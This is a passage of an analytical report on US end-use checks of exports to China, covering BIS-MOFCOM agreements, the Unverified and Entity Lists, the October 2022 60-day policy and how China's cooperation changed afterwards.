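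This puts a lot of pressure on the specialists in Washington who choose the checks. About half of the shipments to the Chinese mainland from the past 12 months are already too old to check, as are about nine tenths of those from the past five years. A file that sits unnoticed for six months is also too old to use. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 23 verifications for China and Hong Kong, approved between fiscal 2020 and 2024, that officers had never conducted. BIS may have lost the right to request any of these that were on the mainland.

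The limit also helps companies that are willing to wait before diverting goods. A company that keeps the machine in its workshop for seven months and then sells it is unlikely to be caught by a check on that shipment, unless BIS had already requested one. A new delivery to the same company would presumably start a new period, but only for the new goods.

For pre-license checks, the waiting time matters more than the deadline. An exporter that had to wait 100 days, when the usual target is 14, would often lose the sale.

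### End-User Statements and company notice

The End-User Statement is a MOFCOM document describing who in China will receive an item and how it will be used. The EAR require American exporters to obtain one for certain licensed goods worth more than $50,000. GAO says the statement is meant to make end-use checks easier, because MOFCOM has confirmed the recipient in writing and has a record to consult when a request for a visit arrives. The requirement also lets MOFCOM learn of many sensitive purchases before the goods ship.

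However, much trade has no statement. Elsewhere, BIS checks shipments that needed no license or had a small value. If the agreement ties visits in China to the statements, as GAO's account implies, BIS has no assured way to check such shipments there. It still approves some checks on them. One of the 23 neglected verifications for China and Hong Kong concerned goods worth $3,150. That verification may have been for Hong Kong, or MOFCOM may consider requests without a statement case by case.

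Neither the Commerce Department's fact sheet nor the House committee's account of the checks mentions whether MOFCOM officials accompany the American officer or how many days' notice the company receives. Surprise visits are very unlikely, because the request has to pass through a ministry, and a company that admitted an American officer without the ministry's permission would be breaking a Chinese order. The committee wanted inspections within 24 hours of a request to leave no time for concealment, whereas a wait of weeks or months leaves ample time.

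### The ban of 2007 and the trusted buyers

MOFCOM can prevent a check without refusing it by leaving the request unanswered, agreeing to the visit but not to a date, or asking for talks about the procedure first. One example is a dispute that began in 2007, involving companies that had already agreed to US checks.

In June 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the validated end-user program, which let selected Chinese companies receive certain controlled goods without individual licenses. Each company had to keep records, certify that it would use the goods only for civilian purposes, and accept on-site reviews by US officials. BIS approved the first five companies that October, after considering their agreement to such reviews among other factors. The five accounted for 18% of the value of licensed trade with China in 2006. Three of them, including Semiconductor Manufacturing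 International Corporation (SMIC), a leading Chinese chipmaker, could receive chipmaking equipment or materials.

MOFCOM objected the same month. Its spokesman, Wang Xinpei, expressed "strong dissatisfaction" that Washington had introduced the program without enough consultation, and said that US officials should not visit any China-registered company for this purpose without MOFCOM's permission. Clif Burns (2007) quoted the remarks in an export law blog post, *We Read People's Daily Online So You Don't Have To*, and wondered whether BIS had already visited the five companies. BIS had not visited them. Commerce officials told GAO that they had skipped visits before approval because they knew the companies well from past licenses.

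In October 2007, China followed its protest with a MOFCOM order that barred Chinese entities from hosting foreign governments for interviews or investigations related to export controls without the ministry's permission. The 2004 agreement had bound the two ministries, but this order bound the companies, so an officer could no longer visit simply at a company's invitation. China also asked BIS not to approve any more validated end users until the two governments had agreed on how to review them.

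In March 2008 a senior MOFCOM official told GAO that the reviews could take place under either the 2004 agreement or a new one written for the program. The Commerce Department chose the 2004 agreement as a stopgap. Using it required End-User Statements, which the program did not, so in April the department asked the five companies to obtain them voluntarily. It also asked MOFCOM for permission to review one company. Chinese officials were receptive, according to the department, but it and MOFCOM then agreed to postpone the review while they negotiated a new procedure.

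When GAO published its findings in September 2008, the companies had accepted reviews and MOFCOM had not refused one, but there had still been no reviews under the program. Commerce was also unprepared. Its officer in Beijing told GAO in March that she knew of no procedures for conducting the reviews, and by September the agencies in Washington had still not agreed on how to select companies for them.

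The delay also made the program less useful to exporters. By June 2008, only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking goods had received any under the program, and 94% of American exports of such equipment to China still went under ordinary licenses. There were several reasons, including an industry slowdown, but one company reported that some suppliers preferred to use their existing licenses rather than go to the trouble of obtaining another End-User Statement.

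GAO recommended that the department suspend the program for China until it had a suitable agreement. The department disagreed, arguing that the 2004 agreement already covered all export control inspections in China. GAO had the better argument, because the department could use the 2004 agreement only if companies voluntarily did paperwork that the program was supposed to spare them, and even then MOFCOM decided when the visit would happen.

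### More than two years without a check

When BIS changed its policy in October 2022, it said that China had allowed no end-use checks for more than two years. The last check must therefore have taken place by early October 2020, during the first year of the pandemic. China had closed its borders to most foreigners that March and kept strict controls on movement until December 2022.

The pandemic probably explains how the stoppage began and many of the individual delays, but it does not easily explain why MOFCOM could not arrange a single visit in more than two years. Local outbreaks closed factories and whole cities, often without warning, and companies had good reason to turn away visitors from another province. But BIS had an officer living in Beijing who did not need to cross the border, and people in China could travel fairly freely during long periods between outbreaks. Trade also continued.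 US export records for China and Hong Kong rose from about 1.57 million in fiscal 2020 to 2.07 million in fiscal 2021, according to the Office of Inspector General.

BIS approved 84 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2020, 84 in 2021 and 62 in 2022. These published totals do not show the gap clearly because they count approvals rather than visits and combine the mainland with Hong Kong, where checks may have continued. BIS could also close a mainland check as unverified without anyone having gone there.

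The House committee's average of 55 checks a year between 2016 and 2021 also obscures the stoppage by averaging over all six years. If it covers only the mainland, all of the roughly 330 checks must have taken place in the first four and three-quarter years, at a usual pace of about 70 a year or more.

The US government responded by making Chinese companies bear the consequences of their government's refusal. A company could now be added to the Entity List if either it or its government failed to cooperate with a check, as Hull (2023), a former acting head of BIS, told a congressional commission.

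### China's case

China's basic argument is about sovereignty. The officers are a foreign government's law enforcement agents, and they come to Chinese territory to find out whether a Chinese company has broken foreign law. Under the ordinary rules of international law, a state needs another country's consent to send agents to investigate there. MOFCOM's 2007 ban was unremarkable in this respect, although many governments consent more readily.

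Chinese law has since strengthened the argument. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, provides for cooperation with other countries under treaties or on the principle of equality and reciprocity. It forbids organizations and individuals in China to send export control information abroad if doing so could harm national security or interests. The Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. A factory manager who showed an American special agent the company's customer records could plausibly fall under either law, so MOFCOM's permission now protects the company as well as the ministry's authority.

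Reciprocity is a stronger point than it was in 2004, when only the United States was asking for visits. China used to be mainly a target of American export controls, but it now uses its own increasingly assertively, according to China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network. Its regulations on dual-use exports, in force since December 2024, allow MOFCOM to verify the foreign end users of Chinese goods and to place those who do not cooperate on a watch list, which closely resembles the American Unverified List. These rules weaken any Chinese claim that checking foreign buyers is improper in itself, but they also give MOFCOM something to ask for in return for allowing American checks.

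China also objects to the export controls that the visits help enforce. The United States decides alone which goods to control and which Chinese companies to restrict, and in 2007 Wang complained that it had not consulted China before launching a program on Chinese soil. China's Export Control Law lets the government take equivalent measures against any country that abuses export controls to harm China. In 2004 American officials presented the visits as a way to increase high-technology trade. As the United States restricts more of that trade, MOFCOM gets less in return for letting the officers in.

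The House committee argues that the United States has no reason to trust assurances from Beijing. It lists commitments it accuses China of breaking and points to the policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian companies share useful technology with the armed forces. Chinese law could require a company to pass on American technology even when American law forbids it. The committee also argues that private checks have become harder. Chinese authorities restricted foreign access to company registration databases and, in March 2023, raided the American due diligence firm Mintz Group and detained five of its local staff.

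The last of these arguments is the most relevant to the visits. If an exporter cannot look up its customer in a registry or hire an investigator, an official visit may be the only independent check left. China's refusal then does more harm to everyone who wants the trade to continue, including the Chinese buyer. China is still entitled, as a sovereign state, to keep the officers out, and the United States is entitled to withhold its goods if it does.

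### Hong Kong

Hong Kong was once easier to check and to supply than mainland China. Until December 2020, BIS treated it as a separate destination from China under US export control law. This mattered for the checks because goods could reach Hong Kong on easier terms and then continue to the mainland. In 2006 the Commerce Department's auditors found that BIS was checking goods in Hong Kong that could have gone on to China without a license, and neglecting goods that would have needed one.

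Hong Kong still differs from the mainland in practice, although the legal difference has gone. It remains a separate customs territory with its own customs service and licensing of strategic goods. The 2004 agreement is with MOFCOM, whose ordinary responsibilities lie on the mainland, so the 180-day limit and the link to End-User Statements may not apply in Hong Kong. In his October 2004 speech, Juster named Hong Kong among the shipping hubs whose authorities wanted to keep illegal trade out of their ports and were working actively with the United States. He was describing policy at the time, and Beijing's control over the city has grown considerably since.

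Easier access to Hong Kong does not make up for poor access to the mainland. Many Hong Kong companies are traders or freight forwarders, so an officer may find only an office and an invoice showing that the goods went to Shenzhen. Confirming that they arrived would require a visit to the mainland, with MOFCOM's permission.

### The truces of 2025 and 2026

There is little public evidence that the trade disputes and truces of 2025 and 2026 changed access to Chinese companies. The truce that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in South Korea in October 2025 dealt with tariffs, rare earths, fentanyl and soybeans, among other things, but the terms the White House published did not include end-use checks.

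The Office of Inspector General's audit of June 2026, whose figures stop in September 2024, gives only indirect evidence of China's terms. The auditors blamed the neglected checks on poor oversight at BIS, and Jeffrey Kessler, in his reply that May, blamed the weaknesses on the previous administration. Neither the auditors nor Kessler complained of Chinese obstruction, but the audit was about how BIS managed its files, and BIS had the auditors remove some details from the public version.

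A change would be hard to see from outside because MOFCOM does not publish its decisions on visits. It could slow them down during a dispute, or speed them up after a truce, without amending the 2004 agreement.

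## What happens to a company whose check is blocked?

BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which slows its purchases of American goods but doesn't forbid them. If the company's government keeps blocking the visit, a committee of US departments can move the company to the Entity List. Its suppliers may then need a license to sell it goods that its competitors can buy without one. Under a timetable BIS set in October 2022, the first step comes 60 days after the request for a visit, and the second begins 60 days after the first.

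### What a listing does to a sale

A hypothetical pump maker in Suzhou buys machine tools that need a license, spare parts that ship under a license exception, and ordinary valves that need no license from the United States. If BIS puts the company on the Unverified List, its suppliers can no longer ship to it under license exceptions, so the spare parts need a license. The valves still don't need one, but the pump maker must sign a statement about them before they ship. The suppliers must also file an electronic export record for every physical shipment, even if its value would otherwise be too low to require one.

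These requirements come from section 744.15 of the EAR and the provisions linked to it. The text in force in August 2026 is in *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. For a company on the Entity List, section 744.11, which BIS publishes as *License requirements that apply to entities*, requires suppliers to get a license for the items specified in the company's entry, which can include everything subject to the EAR.

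| Goods for the pump maker | Not listed | On the Unverified List | On the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tool that needs a license | License | License, with no signed statement | License, under the review policy in the company's entry |
| Spare part under a license exception | No application | License | License, unless the entry allows the exception |
| Valve that needs no license | Ships freely | Ships after a signed statement and an export filing | License, if the entry covers valves |

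Someone with the authority to bind the company must sign and date the statement. It gives the company's full physical addresses (a post office box is not enough) and names the end use, the end user and the country where the goods will end up. The company agrees not to use or resell the goods in breach of the EAR and to provide its export records. One statement can cover repeated shipments of the same goods between the same parties if the supplier keeps a log. The supplier also needs a statement for software and technology, although it has no export record to file if it sends them electronically.

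The company must also agree to cooperate with end-use checks, and help them take place on time, for any item subject to the EAR that it dealt in during the last five years. A company in mainland China can't keep this promise without MOFCOM's permission, and the reported 180-day limit on requests rules out checks on most shipments from those five years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells exporters that they can still deal with a company on the Unverified List, and that a listing does not mean BIS has specific national security concerns about that company. To add a company to the Entity List, however, officials need "specific and articulable facts" that give them reasonable cause to believe the company is involved in activities against US interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

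### Getting on the list and off it

BIS may list a foreign party when it cannot complete a check satisfactorily for reasons outside the US government's control. The regulation's examples are a company that cannot show what happened to the goods, a company that BIS cannot find or contact, and a host government that does not cooperate.

BIS does not have to publish its specific reason for listing a company. It gave one general reason for all 31 Chinese parties that it listed on October 7, 2022. The law firm Akin Gump pointed out in *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* that outsiders could not tell which of them were listed because of their government's conduct. A supplier reading the list therefore can't tell whether a factory lost track of a machine or a ministry failed to answer a letter.

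A company usually gets off the list by passing a check. If the host government won't allow one, BIS can accept other proof. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2013), the rule that created the present system, gives the example of an American exporter who visits the company at its invitation and gives the US government enough information to settle its questions. The listed company has to apply in writing. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, a BIS official, makes the final decision, and section 744.15 sets no deadline for it.

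Removal can be quick. On the day BIS listed the 31 parties, it also removed nine others in China. It had listed seven of those only that February, according to Akin Gump. These removals are hard to reconcile with BIS's claim that China had allowed no checks for more than two years. The law firm Thompson Hine, in *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022), attributes them to end-use checks, which would mean MOFCOM had started admitting officers again before the new policy. BIS wrote only that it had been able to verify the nine, so it may have used the alternative method.

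### The two documents of October 7, 2022

Before 2022, a company whose government blocked a visit had little reason to fear the Entity List. BIS had started the Unverified List in 2002 as a warning to exporters, who had to look more closely at any sale involving a listed party. The 2013 rule gave that list legal effects starting in January 2014 and reserved the Entity List for companies that obstructed a check themselves. BIS wrote that if a government failed to answer a request, there might be no basis for putting the company on the Entity List, particularly if the company's own conduct had not contributed to the failure.

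BIS abandoned this position on October 7, 2022, in a rule and a policy memorandum. The change received little notice because BIS announced its controls on advanced chips the same day, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff observed in *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022).

The 2022 rule *Revisions to the Unverified List* made a host government's sustained lack of cooperation a possible reason to add a company to the Entity List. BIS widened section 744.11 to cover companies "at significant risk" of acting against American interests as well as those already doing so. It also added that such a risk can come from circumstances outside the company's control.

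*Addressing Foreign Government Prevention of End-Use Checks*, a memorandum issued by Matthew Axelrod, then Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, set the deadlines, which do not appear in the regulations. If BIS cannot carry out a check within 60 days of requesting it, it starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the check still hasn't taken place 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. For companies already on the Unverified List because their governments had prevented checks, the second 60-day period began on October 7.

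Lawyers described the first deadline slightly differently. Thompson Hine wrote that BIS would add the company after 60 days, but according to JD Supra's *New BIS Policy Cracks Down*, the deadline only starts the process of adding it. The second reading is more likely because BIS has to publish each addition in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which takes time.

### A worked timetable

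Suppose BIS asks MOFCOM on February 1, 2027, for a visit to the pump maker in Suzhou, gets no reply, and follows the memorandum exactly. The 20 days for publishing the listing is a made-up figure for this example.

| Day | Date | Step | Effect on American suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | February 1 | BIS requests the visit | None |
| 60 | April 2 | BIS starts the Unverified List process | None |
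| 80 | April 22 | BIS publishes the listing | No license exceptions; signed statements and export filings |
| 140 | June 21 | BIS starts the Entity List process | No further change |
| No fixed day | After June 21, if at all | The committee votes to add the company, and BIS publishes the entry | License for the items in the entry |

If BIS published the listing on April 2, it could start the Entity List process on June 1, day 120, the earliest date the policy allows.

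The pump maker could end up on the Unverified List even if MOFCOM refused nothing. Waits between request and inspection in China could exceed 100 days, according to data obtained by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's staff. At that pace, the visit would happen in mid-May, about three weeks after the listing. If the result was favorable, BIS would remove the company from the list, but in the meantime its suppliers would have had to apply for licenses for spare parts.

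The suppliers might also learn of the problem very late, since BIS publishes nothing before the listing. Akin Gump advised companies to ask their business partners in China whether BIS had requested a visit.

### Where officials can stop or slow the process

The process is less automatic than the *BIS Export Enforcement Year Review 2022* makes it sound. The review describes the policy as one that "moves parties" from one list to the next when a government's sustained non-cooperation prevents timely visits.

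Under section 744.15, BIS "may" list a company, so officials must choose to do so and must also decide that the host government caused the delay. A visit can also fail to happen because the officer was ill, the company asked for another date, or the request had the wrong address. For the Entity List, the lack of cooperation must be "sustained", a word that section 744.11 does not define. Axelrod's 60 days is one possible measure, but he stated it as policy.

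BIS doesn't control the second step either. The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Adding a company takes a majority vote, so Commerce needs the support of at least two other departments. Members have to be concerned enough about the company to believe that reviewing sales to it in advance would help BIS prevent violations. They may not be if the pump maker buys only valves. The State Department may also not want a new listing during trade talks with Beijing. If the committee does add the company, it can choose which items the entry covers.

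The committee could probably put a company on the Entity List before either period ends. The grounds in section 744.11 are only examples, and its general wording on uncooperative governments is not limited to companies already on the Unverified List.

### Companies that refuse or disappear

A company that itself obstructs a check can be added directly to the Entity List. Section 744.11 covers companies that deny access, withhold information or give false information. Evasion or delay is enough if it prevents the check or makes it useless, but the company's conduct must be linked to the check's failure.

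A company belongs on the Unverified List if BIS cannot find it, or if it lets the officer in but cannot account for the goods. Axelrod's deadlines do not seem to apply in either case. The law firm Wilson Sonsini read the policy as covering failed checks regardless of who was to blame, but BIS's own summary ties the escalation to host governments preventing checks.

In China it can be difficult to tell whether the company or the government is responsible for a blocked check. Wilson Sonsini noted that many Chinese companies had said their government's policies prevented them from completing the checks. This may be true, but a company with something to hide could give the same explanation, and BIS can verify it only by asking MOFCOM.

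Companies that disappear are often not added to the Unverified List. In a May 2026 audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that none of the 29 checks that ended as unverified in fiscal 2022 led to an addition to the list. In fiscal 2023, 8 of 65 did (12%).

BIS's internal guidelines do not require specialists to nominate a party after an unverified check, so these low figures do not by themselves show that anyone broke a rule. But specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated a party in 19 of the cases but did not. If BIS had listed the parties in all 19, it would have listed parties in 27 of the 94 cases over the two years instead of 8. One of the missed companies had ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, although it was supposedly receiving goods there. The Export Control Officer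 recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

The audit shows how rarely BIS used the list when it left the decision to individual specialists. It does not test the 60-day policy, because fiscal 2022 ended a week before Axelrod issued his memorandum and the auditors did not sort the failed checks by cause. BIS has since agreed to write down a consistent method for nominating parties to both lists.

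### Is it fair to the company?

Critics of the 2022 policy can fairly object that it punishes companies for what their government does. A real factory that would welcome an inspection can be put on the list because MOFCOM has not replied, while the company with no premises in Hong Kong stayed off it. The pump maker cannot make MOFCOM answer, and it cannot lawfully let the officer in without the ministry's involvement.

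BIS acknowledged in the 2022 rule that the risk can result from the government's actions "rather than the actions of the entities themselves". It argues that the risk exists regardless of who causes it, because without timely checks it is less able to prevent diversion or resolve its doubts about a buyer. It sees no reason to treat a buyer it cannot check like one it can.

There is a good case for the Unverified List. Its name is accurate, a listed company can go on buying US goods, and the extra paperwork is roughly what a cautious supplier might ask of a customer nobody has visited. The company can also offer another form of proof, though this may be of limited use in China, where the law restricts sending such records abroad.

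The defense is weaker for the Entity List, where officials are supposed to have specific facts about the company. A blocked visit mainly reflects MOFCOM's decision. If the ministry blocks every visit, BIS learns nothing about the pump maker from being turned away, because honest companies' checks are blocked too. A refusal is more informative if MOFCOM allows most visits and stops a few, because it may be protecting something. Otherwise the case against the company depends on why a specialist in Washington picked it for a check, and there may be no record of that.

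According to its 2022 review, BIS also meant the policy to make end-use checks easier to carry out, which means pressuring governments to admit the officers. That could justify the policy if it works, and honest Chinese companies would benefit too. But this argument is separate from the one about risk, and the companies suffer the consequences of the pressure.

The committee can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. If MOFCOM allowed the check a month after the vote and the officer found every machine in its place, a single department could still keep the pump maker on the list. A company listed only because its government blocked a check should have a quicker way off, such as automatic removal after a favorable check, but the regulations do not provide one.

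### The position in December 2026

The power that BIS gave the committee in 2022 remains in section 744.11. It is less certain that officials still follow Axelrod's deadlines. BIS listed the memorandum among its current *Enforcement Policy Memoranda* in May 2024, under President Biden, but David Peters now holds Axelrod's former post and could drop the two 60-day periods without amending any regulation. BIS has continued to use the Unverified List under President Trump. It added 18 parties in April 2025, five of them in China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 18 Entities Added to Unverified List*, but these additions do not show whether it still follows the deadlines. A Chinese company would be wise to assume that the deadlines apply, though a supplier cannot be sure that BIS will keep to them.

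A newer rule on ownership could make the second step affect more companies. On September 29, 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions of the Entity List and the Military End-User List (a similar list of foreign military buyers) to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed companies (Cleary Gottlieb, *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, 2025). BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, after trade talks with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extends the suspension through January 10, 2027.

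The Unverified List is not among the lists that Cleary Gottlieb names, so the rule appears not to cover it. That would fit BIS's practice. Since the 2013 rule, BIS no longer lists a company merely because it has ties to one on the Unverified List. It checks the related company separately and lists it only if that check also fails. A subsidiary of the pump maker could therefore keep buying as before while its parent was on the Unverified List. But if the suspension ends in January 2027 and the committee later moves the parent to the Entity List, the parent's restrictions would also apply to every foreign company in which it owns at least a half share, including companies that no American officer ever asked to visit.

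## Did the 60-day rule change what China allows?

China allowed many more end-use checks after October 2022, and the new policy is the most likely reason for the initial increase. BIS says China had allowed no checks for more than two years before then. In the following year, BIS completed more than 130. The policy's part in later visits is less clear, because China lifted most of its pandemic restrictions two months after BIS announced the policy, and BIS has published little about its access since.

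### The first ten weeks

On October 7, 2022, BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List. They included ShanghaiTech University, several small optics firms, a vaccine maker in Wuhan, and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading Chinese maker of memory chips. BIS could move them to the Entity List from December 6, so they had good reason to press MOFCOM for a visit.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China* reports that Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, told a Washington audience on December 6 that MOFCOM had become "more forthcoming" about checks. He cautioned that BIS had seen such changes of attitude before, and that whether BIS had reached its goal depended on how long this one lasted.

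Ten days later, BIS removed 26 Chinese parties from the Unverified List because it had verified them, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022). The same rule moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List, and a separate rule moved YMTC there. On August 22, 2023, BIS removed another 27 Chinese parties from the Unverified List because it had verified them, and it moved no Chinese party to the Entity List.

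The press release on the December rules, BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), counts 25 Chinese removals instead of 26. It leaves out Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which makes machines for chip factories, because BIS removed SMEE from one list and added it to the other on the same day.

The names in these rules show that BIS cleared 11 of the 31 in December 2022 and 11 more the following August, so 22 had passed within eleven months. BIS moved YMTC to the Entity List. BIS's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 744* (2025) shows that seven were still on the Unverified List in April 2025. The remaining one, Ningbo III Lasers, had left it by then.

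### YMTC, SMEE and WuXi Biologics

BIS gave a reason other than the 60-day policy for adding YMTC to the Entity List, although the timing fit the policy. BIS put the company on the Unverified List on October 7, the 60 days ran out on December 6, and YMTC was on the Entity List by December 16. According to BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), the departments on the End-User Review Committee had information that YMTC might divert goods to companies already on the Entity List, including the telecommunications company Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. BIS wrote that it was listing YMTC "for reasons not related to the prevention of an end-use check". It took YMTC off the Unverified List only because it does not keep a company on both lists at once.

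This explanation is believable. BIS publicly cited blocked checks against the nine Russian parties on the same day, so it could have done the same with YMTC. But BIS had a diplomatic reason not to blame MOFCOM, which had just become more helpful, and outsiders cannot examine the information about Huawei. It is also not known whether an officer ever visited YMTC. Estevez declined to say whether BIS had checked any particular company, and BIS did not claim to have verified YMTC when it removed the company from the list.

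A successful visit might not have helped. BIS verified SMEE, yet the committee put it on the Entity List that day for acquiring American goods to support China's military modernization. Suppliers to both companies now needed a license for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. Under the December rule on the Unverified List, passing a check does not protect a company from being added to the Entity List later. A company that the United States distrusts on other grounds therefore has less reason to seek a visit.

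WuXi Biologics develops and makes biological drugs for other companies. As the policy promises, BIS removed two of its companies from the Unverified List because it had verified them, one on October 7 and another, in Shanghai, on December 16. WuXi Biologics probably fared differently from YMTC and SMEE because the committee had no separate complaint against it at the time.

The policy cannot have caused the October removal, because BIS announced both on the same day. The Shanghai removal fits the policy's timetable better, but BIS had already satisfied itself about a sister company, so the Shanghai case may have been under way before October.

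### Russia and the unused second step

BIS did carry out its threat against Russia. The nine parties it moved to the Entity List in December 2022 included a port operator's branch in the Russian Far East and a design bureau of the Russian Academy of Sciences. In its notice, BIS cited the "long-term (60 days or greater) prevention of a successful end-use check". It required a license for all items subject to the EAR and adopted a policy of refusing applications.

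By August 2023 BIS had taken 11 Russian parties off the Unverified List, but the policy did not cause the removal of two of them, Radiofizika and Voentelecom. The committee had put both on the Entity List in June 2022, four months before the policy existed, and BIS removed their Unverified List entries more than a year later.

Russia is a poor guide to what BIS would do to China. The United States cut off much of its high-technology trade with Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so nine more Entity List entries cost American exporters little. Moscow also had little to gain by admitting officers. China was still a large market for American suppliers, so the threat of listing mattered more there, but carrying it out would also have cost those suppliers more.

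BIS gave the Chinese parties more time than the Russian ones. On December 16, when it moved the Russian parties, 19 of the 31 Chinese parties from October were still unverified and past the deadline, but BIS moved none of them that day. Eleven of them passed a check by the following August, so waiting seems to have worked in those cases, though BIS may already have scheduled their visits.

The seven parties still on the list in April 2025 are harder to explain. Another 16 parties in mainland China had been on it since before October 2022, including the aircraft makers Changhe Aircraft Industries and Jiangxi Hongdu Aviation, both listed since 2018. Officers may have visited some of these 23 parties and found that the parties could not account for their goods, in which case the deadlines would not apply. Or MOFCOM may have kept blocking the visits while BIS let the deadlines pass.

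BIS did not make any of the transfers of Chinese parties it announced in December 2022 or August 2023 because of a blocked check. If MOFCOM kept refusing some visits, it would have learned that the 60-day deadline was negotiable.

### What the January 2024 testimony says

The figure of more than 130 checks comes from *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* (Kurland, 2024), written testimony to a Senate subcommittee by the senior career official in BIS's enforcement arm. Nobody questioned him about it that day because the subcommittee postponed the hearing when its top Republican, Mitt Romney, was ill, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change*.

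Kurland also wrote that BIS added 63 parties to the Unverified List "in 2023", including 31 in China for failure to schedule timely checks. Those 31 are almost certainly the group added in October 2022, not a new one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 32 Entities Added to Unverified List* reports that BIS added 32 parties worldwide in March 2023, 14 of them in China. Those 32 and the 31 from October add up to 63 for fiscal 2023, which began on October 1, 2022. The additions in calendar 2023, made in March and December, total only 45.

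If this reading is right, the testimony also shows that BIS listed all 31 parties because officials had not managed to schedule a check in time. The October rule gave only a general reason for the listings. The parties also had no chance to respond to the new policy, because BIS listed them the day it announced the policy. Their first real deadline under it was in December.

Kurland's 130 checks are more than twice the average of 55 a year that the House Foreign Affairs Committee gave for 2016 to 2021, and nearly twice the likely pace before the stoppage. The comparison is less impressive because he did not say whether his "China" includes Hong Kong, where checks may have continued throughout the stoppage. The year is also a poor guide to the normal pace because BIS had a backlog to work through. It cleared 53 Chinese parties in December 2022 and August 2023, so if each needed one visit,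 about two fifths of the 130 checks were of companies already on the Unverified List.

BIS has also described the earlier stoppage in two ways. Kurland wrote that the Chinese government had not allowed a check in over two years. BIS's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023), a press release from the previous August, mentions only "lengthy scheduling delays". Both can be true if MOFCOM never refused outright but never settled on a date. (The release also misdates the October listings and the December transfers to February 2022.)

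### Why the visits resumed

BIS said in an August 2023 release that the policy "led directly" to the scheduling of checks in China. The agency was judging its own work, but the timing supports its claim. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List* reports that BIS put 33 Chinese parties on that list in February 2022. BIS had cleared seven of them by October 7. In the ten weeks after it added the threat of the Entity List, it cleared 26 Chinese parties.

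The seven early removals, however, suggest that MOFCOM or the companies had begun to respond to the February listings before BIS announced the 60-day rule. The new policy may have sped up a change that was already starting. If so, the listings still prompted the change, but BIS may have needed less of a threat than it thought.

The end of the pandemic restrictions cannot explain the first wave. China eased its controls nationwide on December 7, 2022, the day after Estevez reported better cooperation and nine days before the 26 removals took effect. Most of the checks behind those removals must have taken place while the restrictions were in force. But those checks were only about 26 of the 130 or more that year. The reopening probably helped a great deal with the remaining hundred or so, some of which would probably have happened in 2023 without the policy.

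Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's trip to China, from August 27 to 30, 2023, came too late to have led to most of the checks, but it may explain the timing of the 27 removals. The Star's *27 Chinese entities taken off US ‘unverified’ list* (2023) notes that BIS announced the removals on August 21 and MOFCOM announced the trip the next day. BIS decides when to publish a removal, and it could have held several months of favorable results to publish just before the trip. If so, the timing was a gesture by Washington, made after China had already allowed the visits.

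A wider thaw in US-China relations is harder to rule out. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, in the middle of the ten weeks, and MOFCOM may have had instructions to be helpful. But relations deteriorated sharply in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and BIS still completed enough checks to clear 27 parties by August. If diplomacy had been the main cause, the balloon incident should have interrupted the visits. It may have done so for a while, but the published totals are too coarse to show a gap of two or three months.

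The dates of individual requests and visits would help to separate these explanations:

- If the threat of listing mattered most, visits should bunch up shortly before each 60-day limit, and companies close to a limit should get their visits first.
- If the end of the restrictions mattered most, visits should jump in early 2023 for listed and unlisted companies alike.
- If diplomacy mattered most, visits should fall after the balloon incident and rise again before Raimondo's trip.

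BIS should have these dates in its case management system but has not published them, and the Commerce Department's auditors found in 2020 that dates in the system were often unreliable. On the available evidence, the threat of listing best explains what China allowed in the autumn of 2022, and the reopening probably did much to keep the visits going in 2023.

### More visits, but better ones?

There is little evidence that the visits became more thorough. The policy is based on whether a check happens on time, so MOFCOM can satisfy it by arranging a short, well-prepared visit. Kurland reported how many checks BIS had completed, but not how many had unfavorable results, how long companies had to prepare or what the officers could see.

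Twenty-two of the 31 in the October group passed within eleven months, perhaps because most were honest companies whose checks their government had delayed. That would fit Kurland's statement that the problem was scheduling. But MOFCOM could also have offered the easiest visits first and left sensitive sites until last.

American officials were still asking for better terms in August 2023. Raimondo said her delegation had been "clear about how we expect end-use checks to happen and to be enabled", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China*. The two governments set up a group to exchange information on export control enforcement, which first met during her trip. Matthew Axelrod led the American side. Raimondo refused China's request to relax controls on advanced technology and came home without concrete Chinese promises. The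 group gave BIS a place to complain about delays, but as far as is publicly known, it did not change the terms of the 2004 agreement.

### Signs that the cooperation lasted

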